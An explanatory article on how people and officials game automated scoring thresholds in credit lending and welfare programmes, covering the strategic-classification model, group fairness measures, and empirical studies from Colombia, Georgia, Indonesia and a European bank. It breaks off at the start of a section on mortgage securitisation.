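# How strategic behaviour biases training data and the fairness of automated decisions in public and financial institutions

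## Automated decisions and the people who respond to them

Many public and financial institutions use scores to make decisions. Banks score loan applicants, welfare agencies score households, and tax authorities score returns. Staff or software then use a cutoff to decide which cases to act on. The scores mostly come from statistical models, which analysts fit to past cases on the assumption that new cases will resemble them. That assumption is weak wherever people care about the result and can change the records behind it. Someone who learns that a bank counts open credit lines can open another one, and a clerk who wants a neighbour to get a benefit can record the neighbour's house as smaller than it is. Economists and computer scientists call this strategic behaviour, a term that covers legal acts as well as fraud.

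When enough people change their records to get a better decision, the records no longer mean what they meant when analysts built the model, and the institution makes more mistakes. These mistakes affect some groups more than others, because changing a record takes money, time or inside knowledge, which some groups have more of. A rule that treats identical records identically can therefore still favour one group. If the institution later fits a new model to the altered records, that model will be distorted too.

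### From records to a decision

Lenders rarely publish how they build a credit score, but staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, built one for a study and described each step. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains that they started with about 300,000 credit records held by the credit bureau TransUnion in June 2003. Each record came with 312 summary facts, such as the age of the person's oldest account or the number of serious late payments. A fact that a decision rule uses as input is called a feature.

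The staff then looked at what each person did over the following 18 months. Anyone who fell 90 or more days behind on an account counted as "bad". Anyone who kept at least one account in good order, with no bad or doubtful ones, counted as "good". This recorded outcome is the label that a model learns to predict. The staff excluded people who fit neither description when building the model.

Training connects features to labels. In this case an algorithm added features one at a time, choosing those that best separated people labelled good from those labelled bad, and stopped when another feature made too little difference. The resulting model gave each person a single score, which the staff rescaled so that 25 meant a quarter of the sample scored that low or lower.

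An institution that uses scores to make decisions picks a threshold and accepts people who score at or above it. (With poverty scores, a household is eligible at or below the threshold.) The best-known threshold in American mortgage lending is 620, which *Credit Score Doctors* (Hu, Huang and Simonov, 2020) traces to the guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy home loans from lenders. A lender can still approve someone below 620 by hand, but lenders told the researchers that a manual review took about two working days, against 60 to 90 minutes with the automated system. Few lenders can afford that on thin margins. Further cutoffs at 680 and 740 divide borrowers into bands, and the interest rate is roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower in each higher band.

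Steps like these shape incentives, because five more points are worth a great deal to someone at 615 but very little to someone at 625. The steps are still in place. In October 2026, the trade publication National Mortgage Professional reported that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were aligning their pricing across two rival scores, Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0.

### Improvement and manipulation

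A credit score depends partly on utilisation, the share of a card's limit that the holder is using. Suppose a woman owes $3,000 on a card with a $4,000 limit, so her utilisation is 75%. She can lower it to 50% by paying off $1,000, or by getting the bank to raise her limit to $6,000, which leaves her debt unchanged.

Paying down debt is improvement because it changes a feature and also raises the quality the institution cares about, here the borrower's ability to repay. Getting a higher credit limit is manipulation because it changes the feature but leaves that quality unchanged. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction, and they count taking out a new loan to repay an old one as manipulation.

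The line between gaming and real improvement has little to do with honesty, since asking for a higher credit limit is legal. Nor can an institution always draw it by sorting features into good and bad ones. Podimata's (2025) survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, describes models that divide features into causal features, which change a person's real outcome when the person changes them, and proxy features, which do not. Under this scheme, the number of credit cards someone holds is a proxy. Utilisation is harder to classify, because a drop from 75% to 50% can be either kind of change, depending on how the borrower achieved it. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, avoid this difficulty by comparing actions instead. They contrast opening dummy credit accounts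 to make utilisation look lower with becoming better able to repay on time.

The distinction matters in practice if people whose scores have recently risen are worse risks than their scores suggest. Hu and colleagues tested this on first-time American home buyers between 2000 and 2012. They compared buyers who had moved up into a score band during the previous year with buyers who had already been in that band a year earlier. In the band from 620 to 679, 32.9% of those who had just moved up fell seriously behind on at least one account within four years, compared with 24.2% of the others. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for the score itself.

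This is evidence that the score had become less informative, but it is weaker evidence of the reason. A buyer may have worked to raise her score, or she may have bought a house after it happened to rise. The researchers do not rule out the second explanation, though they doubt it explains everything. Most people could not easily monitor their scores in those years, and the gap was wider in cities where house prices had risen fastest, where a buyer had most to gain from a better score.

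### Who can change a record

Applicants often learn how to raise their credit scores from someone else. One of the three *Credit Score Doctors* researchers arrived in the United States with a minimal credit score, and his estate agent told him to borrow against his old car. Three one-month loans of $5,000 raised his score by more than 140 points, to 745. The agent and a bank loan officer the agent had recommended arranged the loans, and both stood to gain from a sale.

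Loan officers can also adjust the application itself. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which officers who could use only recorded facts made repeated attempts to get a loan over a cutoff. In other fields, a local official who surveys households for a poverty score can enter answers that make a family look poorer, and an insurer that receives more public money for sicker members has a reason to record more diagnoses.

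Sometimes an intermediary sells the altered record. American rules require lenders to consider cards on which an applicant's spouse has made the applicant an "authorised user", someone who may use the card without owing the debt. Credit bureau files generally did not show which authorised users were spouses, so scoring models traditionally counted the cards of all authorised users. In 2007, companies began selling authorised-user places on strangers' accounts. The customer paid a fee and never received a card, but years of the stranger's good payment history were added to the customer's credit record.

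Avery and colleagues estimated the effect of such a purchase by adding one old, spotless account to every file in their sample and recomputing the scores. Scores rose by an average of 6.9 points on their 100-point scale, and by 22.4 points for people whose own oldest account was less than two years old. These are simulated gains from a very good account, and they don't measure how many people bought one. They do show that a borrower's score could change considerably even if the borrower had not.

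### Goodhart's law and the game

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, states that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original formulation. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, by Milli, Miller and colleagues, quotes the popular version, "Once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

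*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the law with books. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school could in theory use the number of books at home to choose its pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the school uses this number can buy books nobody will read. The school then learns nothing about the child from the number.

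The same paper turns the problem into a game, and strategic classification has since become the name for the whole family of models in which an institution sets a decision rule first and people then choose which features to show. Game theorists call this order of play a Stackelberg game: one side commits itself, and the other responds. Podimata sets it out in five steps, which for a lender go like this:

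1. An applicant has some true record x. The lender does not know it.
2. The lender publishes a rule f, which accepts some records and rejects others.
3. The applicant looks at the rule and at her own record.
4. She weighs what acceptance is worth to her against the manipulation cost, meaning what it would take in money, time, knowledge or risk to turn x into some other record x′. She chooses the x′ that leaves her best off.
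5. She submits x′, and the lender applies the rule to that.

An applicant with true record x picks the record x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and c is the cost of the change. (Hardt and colleagues write rejection as −1, which makes acceptance worth 2 but changes only the scale.) She will therefore accept a cost of up to 1 to get in. Applicants whose true records already pass have no reason to change them, and those far below the threshold stay put because the change would cost more than acceptance is worth. Only those in a band just below the threshold move, and they move exactly far enough to cross it.

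The lender wants to judge an applicant's original features, x, but sees only the features after any strategic change, x′. Knowing the costs of such changes does not solve this. A record exactly at the threshold may belong to someone who started there or to someone who moved up from the bottom of the band, and the lender cannot tell which. A rule is naive if analysts trained it as if people would not respond to it.

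The basic game assumes that every applicant knows the rule and calculates correctly, that the institution knows what manipulation costs, and that nothing applicants do improves their actual qualifications. Podimata calls full knowledge of the rule a useful assumption but far from reality, and Avasarala and colleagues point out that banks and credit bureaus do not disclose their exact formulas. People can still learn a rule piecemeal. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance novelists who traded tips in private chat groups on how to manipulate Amazon's book recommendations. Mortgage applicants can learn the rule more easily because the 620 credit score threshold is in the guidelines. The game fits best where the threshold is public and applicants have someone nearby who knows how to manipulate the decision.

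### Errors and fairness between groups

An institution makes a false positive when it accepts an unqualified person and a false negative when it rejects a qualified one. Comparing groups also requires each group's acceptance rate, the share of its members the institution accepts, and its qualification rate, the share who actually meet the standard.

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates only among the qualified members of each group. In lending, this means that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. It does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

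Equal opportunity and demographic parity can disagree even when the lender makes no mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 40 of 100 in another, and the lender accepts exactly those applicants. This satisfies equal opportunity, since every qualified person in both groups gets a loan, but violates demographic parity, since the acceptance rates are 60% and 40%. Hardt, Price and Srebro raise this as an objection to demographic parity. They also object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched.

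"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares fairness measures on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Under a single profit-maximising threshold, Black borrowers who would not have defaulted were markedly less likely to get a loan than their counterparts in other groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group to achieve equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum possible profit, while demographic parity kept 69.8%.

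Equal opportunity depends on the label, because the label decides who counts as qualified. In the same data, a score of 620 corresponded to an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a given new loan. The calculation also holds the scores fixed, leaving out any changes people make to their records when the thresholds move.

### Two groups with unequal costs

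A small example with invented numbers shows what happens when people do respond. It simplifies a model by Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), who prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that when one group can manipulate at lower cost, the institution's errors favour that group. Their model requires the institution to apply one rule to everybody, as lenders and schools usually must. Cost in the model depends on the sacrifice involved as well as the price, so the same test-preparation course counts as a higher cost for a family that must give up more to buy it.

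Groups A and B are the same size. In each, true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people whose true score is 0.5 or above are qualified, so half of each group is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to everyone. People can raise the score the institution sees without changing their true score, at a cost of 5 per unit in group A and 10 per unit in group B. Since nobody will spend more than 1, members of A can raise that score by at most 1/5, or 0.2, and members of B by at most 1/10, or 0.1.

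Suppose the institution sets its rule naively, using records from before anyone responded to it. In those records, a score of 0.5 perfectly separates the qualified from the unqualified, so the institution publishes a threshold of 0.5. A member of A with a true score of 0.35 raises it by 0.15 at a cost of 0.75, for a net gain of 0.25. The same increase would cost a member of B 1.5, so they do nothing. Everyone in A with a true score of at least 0.3 ends up at or above the threshold, as does everyone in B with a true score of at least 0.4. The institution therefore accepts 70% of A and 60% of B, although only half of each group is qualified.

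## Manipulated poverty scores in Colombia, Georgia and Indonesia

The costs in that example are invented, but poverty scoring offers real evidence of manipulation because governments store the answers behind each score, often for millions of families. Economists have used these files to find altered records and, in some cases, to work out who altered them.

### How a proxy means test works

In many poorer countries most families pay no income tax, so officials cannot look up who is poor. They can instead use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from easily observed facts such as housing and assets. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Analysts first survey a sample of households about what they spend and what they own. They then fit a regression that weights each item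 by how well it predicts spending. Every few years, interviewers go door to door and record the same items for each household that might be poor, and a computer applies the weights. Households on the poor side of a threshold qualify for benefits. In Indonesia's 2015 round, interviewers visited 25 million households, about 40% of the country.

Colombia's first poverty-scoring system, known as Sisbén, used a simple table of points to score each family from 0 (poorest) to 100 based on education, housing, household make-up and utilities. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and later for other programmes. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied Sisbén records from 1994 to 2003.

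The appendix to Camacho and Conover's article lists the points for every answer, so anyone can calculate a score. A hypothetical couple with two small children live in two rooms with brick walls, a cement floor and a zinc roof without a ceiling. They have piped water, a toilet connected to the sewer, and rubbish collection. Both parents finished primary school and work. The main earner is self-employed without social security, and income per head is 0.3 of the minimum wage. They own four basic appliances but no washing machine. They get 6.44 points for education, 18.28 for housing, 5.65 for household make-up and 17.36 for utilities, for a total of 47.73, so they do not qualify.

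If the form shows three appliances instead of four, the score is 46.80 and the family qualifies. An income per head of 0.2 times the minimum wage would also be enough, with a score of 46.39. The parents could leave the refrigerator with a neighbour before the interview. The interviewer could leave it off the form, the clerk who types up the form could omit it, or someone in the town hall could tell the clerk to. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families lending each other children, since a family with more children scores lower.

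These scores are weighted sums and regression formulas, much simpler than most models that computer scientists now study. Newer models are also vulnerable because the manipulation happens before anyone applies the formula. When a family hides its refrigerator, a machine-learning model receives the same false answer as a scoring table. A better model can make better use of honest answers, and Colombia has moved towards such models. In slides for the country's planning department, Pabon credits machine learning with cutting the errors of the newest Sisbén by more than 20 points, counting both poor families left out and better-off families let in. That gain depends on households continuing to answer as they did in the data used to build the model.

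### The jump at 47

Colombia's national government wrote the questionnaire and the software that calculated the poverty score. Municipalities chose when to interview, sent out the interviewers and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the planning department explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

Camacho and Conover examined about 18 million urban records. Poverty varies gradually from family to family, so there is no natural reason for far more people to score 46 than 48. To check, researchers plot how many people have each score, fit one curve to the scores below the threshold and another to those above it, and measure the gap between the two curves at the threshold. Economists call it bunching when there is a large gap there, with too many cases on the favourable side.

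From 1994 to 1997 the gap at 47 was between 0.02 and 0.08 on the researchers' measure, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998, grew to 1.68 by 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003.

Bunching at the threshold can have causes other than manipulation, so the researchers tested for them. One possibility was that the formula itself favours scores just below 47. They counted how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score and found no jump at 47 or anywhere else. Another was the recession that cut Colombia's output by 4.2% in 1999, which surely made some families poorer. But a recession would lower scores across the whole distribution, and it would show up in other data too. The researchers used national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 to calculate the score each family would have had. These surveys did not affect anybody's benefits,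 so respondents had no obvious reason to lie, and the scores show no jump in any of the three years. According to a policy note from the Universidad de los Andes, the survey scores also kept the shape that Sisbén scores had before the formula was known.

Better targeting of poor neighbourhoods by municipalities would not explain the sudden drop in the number of families at a score of 47, because it would bring in families at 20 and 30 as well as at 46. There is also little sign that targeting improved, since the number of interviews in poorer and richer areas stayed fairly steady apart from peaks around elections.

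However, a bunching test detects only manipulation that places people just past the threshold. One Colombian municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. They came from different neighbourhoods, but their records had the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data clerk. The test misses these records because they don't add to the excess of scores at 46 and 47.

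### False answers with correct sums

To find manipulated scores, Camacho and Conover looked for families whose points in all four parts of the score exactly matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. They then flagged the municipalities and months where such matches were most common. This gave about 415,000 people, 97% of whom scored below 47, compared with 50% of people in the 1993 national survey. Officials recorded 91% of the suspicious interviews after 1997.

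Some of these matches may be genuine, since neighbours in a poor district often have similar houses and jobs. Poor families would be overrepresented among genuine matches, which makes the 97% a little less striking, but coincidence cannot explain 45,000 identical scores in a day.

The researchers recalculated every score from the stored answers to find out whether manipulators had changed the final scores or the answers themselves. If a clerk had typed 46 over a true score of 52, the stored answers would still add up to 52. The recorded points matched the recalculated ones in more than 99% of households for housing and utilities, and in 97.5% for education. They matched in only 88.6% for household make-up, but most of that gap came from the minimum wage figure that clerks had to enter, which they could easily get wrong by accident. The number of households also drops sharply at a recalculated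 score of 47. Most of the manipulation must therefore have taken place in the answers.

Some exceptions were cruder. In four municipalities of one region, some families had whole-number scores that the formula cannot produce, all below the threshold. Another group of 14,354 families, mostly in eight municipalities, had zero points for everything.

Checking the arithmetic behind a score won't reveal a false answer, which has to be compared with information from another source. Colombia's National Planning Department (DNP) later compared Sisbén with health and pension databases and had counted 384,000 inconsistent cases by August 2016 (DNP, 2016). It planned to add more databases and to visit homes. El Palpitar (2016), a regional news outlet, cited the department's director as saying that 80,071 people in the database earned more than 3.8 million pesos a month and 232,747 were dead. The high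 earners may have lied or may have found better jobs since their interviews, and the dead were mostly still listed because nobody had updated the file.

The current version, Sisbén IV, leaves fewer opportunities to alter answers after the interview. According to DNP (2020), interviewers now enter answers on mobile devices and scan identity cards, and a central database has replaced the monthly files from each municipality. The newspaper El Cronista reports that groups based on income and living conditions have replaced the point scores. Families near the boundary of a group can still gain by misreporting their circumstances.

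### What a lowered score was worth to a mayor

The pattern in the answers suggests that people who handled the data changed it in an organised way, and Camacho and Conover looked for a motive in local politics. In their model, a mayor can win votes by interviewing more families before an election or by lowering scores. In the early years many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify, so interviews appealed to voters, and municipalities carried out unusually many around elections. Later, people learned that they needed a low score, and by then officials had the formula, which made cheating much easier. After 1998 the peaks in interviews disappear and the jump at 47 takes their place. In the published article, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the timing of interviews strategic and the lowering of scores corrupt.

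If votes were the motive, there should be more cheating where each vote matters more. In the six months before a mayoral election, the jump was larger by about 0.18 of a standard deviation when the previous race had been closer by one standard deviation. This estimate rests on only 132 observations, but it is more convincing because the closeness of the race had no detectable effect on the jump between six and twelve months before an election, or in the same months one year earlier.

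Oversight appears to have reduced manipulation slightly. Municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers had smaller jumps, by roughly 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in either measure. These figures compare different municipalities at the same time, and those with many newspaper readers also differ in other ways that could explain the smaller jumps.

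Colombian mayors cannot serve two terms in a row, but they still have a motive to manipulate poverty scores. Their parties want to win elections, and many mayors later run for other posts.

### Families who ask for a new interview

In Georgia, households manipulated the scores. The country's main poverty programme, Targeted Social Assistance, pays monthly cash benefits that fall in steps as the poverty score rises. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) studies the largest step, at a score of 65,000. Under the January 2019 rules, a couple with two children received 30 lari a month per family member plus 50 per child if they scored just below this threshold, but only the child payments if they scored just above it. The difference was 120 lari (about $42) a month, and the average family in the study lived on 288 lari a month.

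A family that thinks its score is wrong can ask for a free new interview a year after the first. The Social Service Agency, which runs the programme, also orders new interviews, for example when a child is born or a family member gets a better-paid job.

In the records of families' first interviews, scores run smoothly through 65,000. In their last interviews, scores cluster just below 65,000 and are sparse just above it. About 10% of families just under 65,000 asked for a new interview, and the share was 20 percentage points higher among families just over it. Interviews ordered by the agency show no such jump. Requests also do not jump at 57,000, where the benefit falls by only 10 lari per person.

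Having both the first and final scores makes it possible to check the usual way of measuring bunching. Most researchers see only the final scores, so they fit a smooth curve to the scores away from the threshold and use it to estimate how many families would have been near the threshold without manipulation. With this method, McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimated that 13.3% of families were missing from just above 65,000. When they used the actual first scores instead of the curve, they got 11.4%. Their direct estimate of successful requests caused by the threshold was 11.7%. The similarity of the three figures gives some confidence in bunching estimates from places with poorer records.

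McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat a request for a new interview as an attempt at manipulation. But a family with a genuine mistake on its form also has much more reason to complain if the mistake costs it 120 lari a month, so the requests do not prove that 11.7% of families cheated. About half of the requests led to a lower score and a higher benefit. The changes families made between interviews are better evidence of cheating.

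The researchers compared families that had asked for a second interview with families that the agency had chosen to visit again. Those that had asked were more likely to have lost livestock and other movable farm assets since the first visit. They also reported lower salaries and said that they occupied a smaller share of the house. Their land, buildings and housing quality, which are harder to hide than livestock, did not change.

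Some families may have sold their missing cows rather than hidden them, but the data cannot show which families did so. A sale makes the record accurate, but it may leave the family with less to live on.

Individual manipulators could not be identified, but the families whose decision to ask depended on scoring just above 65,000 were more rural than the rest. They were 24% more likely to own livestock, 39% more likely to have a cattle shed or granary, and 59% more likely to own a car or tractor, though only 4% of the whole sample owned one. They were also somewhat poorer, and about 20% less likely to be in the top third of earned income. Theoretical models usually predict that advantaged groups manipulate more, but almost everyone in this sample was poor, and the families with the most to hide were rural.

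McConnell and Millán-Quijano put the cost at 109,266 lari a month, nearly all of it in higher benefits. They calculate that this is 25% of what the programme first paid the 4,854 families with initial scores between 65,000 and 70,000, not 25% of its whole budget. The share is large partly because these families began with little more than child payments, about 91 lari each. The researchers call the cost a lower bound because it leaves out lost taxes, but it also counts as a loss any money that went to families whose first score really was wrong.

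### A television under a tarp

In Indonesia, families know the questions but not how much each item counts, because the government keeps its formula secret. Banerjee and colleagues investigated whether merely asking about an item would change what people report and what they buy. If a programme treats televisions as a sign of wealth, poor families might stop buying them, much as people in eighteenth-century England boarded up windows to avoid a tax on them. Going without livestock, phones or toilets for the same reason would do families real harm.

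With the help of Indonesia's government, researchers added questions to the 2015 census used to choose beneficiaries. A random half of the country's 34 provinces got a question about flat-screen televisions, and the other half got one about the number of rooms. A separate draw gave each province a question about either SIM cards or modern toilets. The new answers never entered the formula, but only a small group of officials knew that.

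The national household survey took place about six months after the census and has no link to benefits. In provinces where census interviewers had asked about televisions, people were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report having one in the survey. Only 11% of households reported one, so this was a fall of about 15%. The census questions on rooms, SIM cards and toilets had no detectable effect.

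The researchers conclude that at least 96% of the fall in televisions was in what people told the interviewers. A market research firm supplied monthly sales figures from shops that sold 85% to 90% of the country's large flat-screen televisions. To explain the survey result, sales in the provinces with the television question would have had to drop by 61%. They did not drop, and the researchers can rule out a fall of more than about 4%. SIM card records from phone companies show no clear fall either, but those estimates are much less precise because there is only one figure per province each year.

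Families can hide a television under a tarp more easily than they can misreport the number of rooms to an interviewer who walks through the house. The researchers rebuilt the government's formula with the new questions included and calculated that denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of benefits by 12 percentage points. Denying one of the other items would have raised it by 3.5 to 7 points. Families did not have these figures, but they may have guessed that a flat-screen television makes a household look well off.

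The effect had disappeared by March 2017, perhaps because people had forgotten the census or stopped worrying about it. The result also depends partly on the researchers' adjustments for earlier differences between districts. Without these adjustments, the effect is still statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the fact that four questions were tested.

The experiment also raises a doubt about a method that worked well in Colombia. Camacho and Conover treated household surveys as honest because the answers did not affect benefits. In Indonesia, people seem to have changed their answers in that kind of survey, perhaps because they did not believe that one part of the government would keep their answers from another. Colombia's 1993 survey avoids this problem because it took place before Sisbén existed, but the 1997 and 2003 surveys may not. If people made themselves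 look poorer in those surveys too, the comparison would understate how many Sisbén scores officials had lowered.

The two methods also need different conditions. Families in Indonesia did not know their scores, so they could not aim for a threshold. A smooth distribution of scores there would therefore not have shown that people were honest.

### Who gained and who was displaced

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million Colombians had their scores lowered between 1994 and 2003, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified based on household surveys. This cost around 7% of the health and social security budget. Manipulation only lowered scores, so it did not directly disqualify anyone, but poorer people lost out because the same money could have paid for more help for them.

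It is harder to tell whether the people whose scores were lowered deserved help. A person with a score of 47 lived, on average, on 0.15 of the minimum wage, or about $49 a month, so many of those just above the threshold were poor by any ordinary standard. Officials made the programme fairer if they lowered scores for needy families that the formula had misjudged, but if they did it for supporters, they took money from the poor to buy votes. Camacho and Conover leave the question open because the files hold only the altered answers. Their analysis also compares municipalities, so it cannot show which kinds of family within a town were favoured. It does suggest that luck played a part, since two equally poor families may have had different chances depending on how close the local mayor's last race was.

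More is known about the families who gained in Georgia. They were mostly rural and somewhat poorer than others with similar scores. They seem to have spent more on their children, mainly on clothes, though this finding comes from a survey of only 1,670 households. A town family with the same first score and no animals to move had fewer ways to lower it and so probably lost out, though nobody has measured this directly. Georgia pays everyone who falls under the threshold, so a family that got under it did not take another's place. The state funded the extra payments with money it could have used to raise benefits or extend them to more people.

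If the agency decides that a family gave false information, it stops all the family's benefits for at least a year. McConnell and Millán-Quijano find that women in families that tried and failed to manipulate their scores took more formal jobs afterwards, and they argue that successful manipulation discouraged women from working. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because their estimates for successful families also show an increase in formal work, though a somewhat smaller and much less precisely estimated one.

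In Indonesia no one gained or lost, because the answers about televisions never counted towards anything. Had they counted, households that falsely denied owning a flat-screen television would have had an immediate advantage over similar owners who told the truth. The experiment cannot show how many places poorer families would have lost as a result. It also did not measure lying in the census itself, because its results came from the later survey.

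## Altered records in lending and health insurance

Families and local officials make most of the changes to poverty records. In lending and health insurance, companies and their staff handle the records, and they often earn more when the records look a certain way. Some of their changes are false entries much like those in Colombia, while others leave every entry accurate but still make the score wrong.

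### Loan officers who try again

At one large European bank, loan officers could not overrule the computer's decisions, but they typed in many of the facts it used. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) covers all 242,011 consumer loan applications at the bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank rated each applicant from 1 (safest) to 24 (riskiest). The rating combined an outside credit score, a score for personal traits such as age and sex, the customer's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, expenses, assets and debts. Until the end of 2008, applicants needed a rating of 14 or better. On 1 January 2009 the bank's managers, worried about the economy, tightened the threshold to 11.

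An officer whose customer failed the rating could change an entry and request a new one. Officers requested 442,255 ratings, or 1.83 per application. The bank's official systems kept only the last rating for each application. The researchers could see the earlier ones because a little-used risk management system had archived them, which the officers generally did not know.

Officers had good reason to try again. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of their salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans and not on whether customers repaid. The bank also ranked officers every week and left their sales targets unchanged when it tightened the threshold.

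On 4 May 2009, one officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a net income of €1,900 a month. The rating was 12, one notch short of passing. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer put the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan. This last change is unlikely to have been the correction of a typing error, because the officer went back to a figure already replaced.

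Repeated attempts were most common just beyond the threshold. After the bank tightened the threshold in January 2009, officers made an average of 1.93 attempts for applications that first scored 11 and 2.76 for those that first scored 12. In 2008, when 12 was still a pass, the jump came between 14 (2.09 attempts) and 15 (3.23). The bank changed nothing else about the ratings or the bonuses in January 2009, so the threshold very likely caused the extra attempts.

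Among loans at the threshold, those that took more than two attempts defaulted more often than others with the same final rating. This would not be expected if officers had only been fixing honest mistakes, even if they took more care when a loan was at stake. Among loans with a final rating exactly at the threshold of 14 in 2008, 12.15% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those with one or two. At the new threshold of 11, the figures were 10.11% and 7.83%. Berg and colleagues found no significant difference for ratings further from the threshold. They also found that the applicant's initial rating predicted default, while the improvement between the first attempt and the last did not.

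Officers seem to have manipulated debts and expenses more than income. An officer needs a document to support a higher income but can leave out a debt without one. Loans whose recorded debts or costs fell between attempts defaulted more often, as did loans with attempts in quick succession. The bank filed copies of documents such as the salary certificate with each loan agreement, but its risk managers checked only a random sample afterwards. Generative AI has since made convincing payslips easy to produce, so income may now be easier to falsify than it was for these officers.

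The bank therefore overrated customers who had started just short of the threshold, and it kept the altered figures as its official record. Analysts who later fitted a model to that record would see people recorded as owing €10,000 defaulting unusually often, and would rate people who really owed €10,000 as riskier than they were. Berg and colleagues did not test this effect on later models, but it follows from the bank keeping the altered figures.

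Officers made more attempts for larger loans and fewer for people who already had an account or a loan with the bank. Existing customers' ratings depended more on account activity, which officers could not change, so a new customer just short of the threshold was easier to push over it. A customer's chances also depended on which officer they met, since officers with few recent sales tried more often. Any difference by sex or ethnicity would have to be inferred from these patterns.

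In the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They found manipulation among officers throughout the bank, and low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year.

An experiment at another lender supports the view that pay drives such behaviour. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied officers who were switched from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. Origination rates rose by 31%, loan sizes by 15% and default rates by 28%. These increases reflect every change in the officers' behaviour, including honest but more generous lending, so they do not show the effect of false entries alone.

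### Rented credit histories and disputed debts

Borrowers can also alter their credit files before they approach a lender, for example by paying to be added as authorised users on strangers' credit cards. Avery and colleagues simulated such a purchase, using a card opened in March 1987 with a $15,000 limit and a $1 balance. They calculated the average gain in credit score points and how many people would move from one lending category to the next.

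More than a quarter of the 56,000 people in the subprime range, which lenders treat as high-risk, moved up to near-prime. More than a third of the near-prime group moved up to prime or better. Renting a credit history helped most when a person's file contained little information, and did little to offset a bad record. Among subprime borrowers with at most two accounts of their own, 46.8% rose to near-prime and another 3.6% to prime. Among subprime borrowers with two or more late payments in the past two years, only 7.9% rose to near-prime.

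Relatives probably add most genuine authorised users to their accounts, and this happens more often in some groups than in others. Over a third of the 232,467 people in the study with enough credit history for a score were authorised users on at least one account. White people were authorised users more often than other groups, and only 19.9% of Black people were. Single people and people under 30 were also authorised users less often.

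These differences in access had little effect on scores. Genuine authorised-user accounts raised their holders' scores by an average of 0.49 points on a 100-point scale, and the median change was zero. Married women gained 0.56 points and married men 0.20. Only people with very few accounts or very short histories gained much, about 5 points. The simulated purchase also had similar effects across demographic groups. However, the study had no data on actual buyers, so it cannot show which groups used the service or how often they later defaulted.

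The credit records behind the Federal Reserve model predate the trade in rented authorised-user accounts. The model therefore learned how well genuine authorised-user accounts predict repayment, and it gave rented accounts the same weight. Avery and colleagues confirmed that the genuine accounts carry some information by refitting the model without them. The largest gap between the score distributions of good and bad borrowers, a standard measure of accuracy, fell from 57.1 to 57.0, and accuracy fell more for people with thin or short files.

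Removing authorised-user accounts from scoring models would thus stop the trade with little loss of accuracy, but some authorised users would lose more points than others. Refitting without these accounts lowered authorised users' scores by 0.30 points on average, and by 5.21 points for those with at most two accounts of their own. VantageScore already ignores authorised-user accounts, while Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, chose to give them less weight.

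The rule that protects spouses' accounts was also meant to make credit fairer to women. In the 1970s, American women complained that they could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts in their husbands' names alone. By 2003, married women had almost as many accounts of their own as married men, with an average of 16.69 compared with 16.72.

Some borrowers remove bad entries from their credit files instead of adding good ones. American credit bureaus must block debts that a consumer reports as the result of identity theft, and a borrower can falsely report her own debt this way. If the claim succeeds, her score rises, and the label used to train a model may also be wrong. The Federal Reserve staff, like other model builders, took their labels from credit files, so when a default disappears from the file, someone who failed to pay can be labelled a good borrower.

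### Loans made to be sold

In American mortgage lending before the 2008 crisis, loans with the same recorded details became riskier, even where nobody had altered a record. Lenders were selling a growing share of their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) report that lenders sold about 30% of new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

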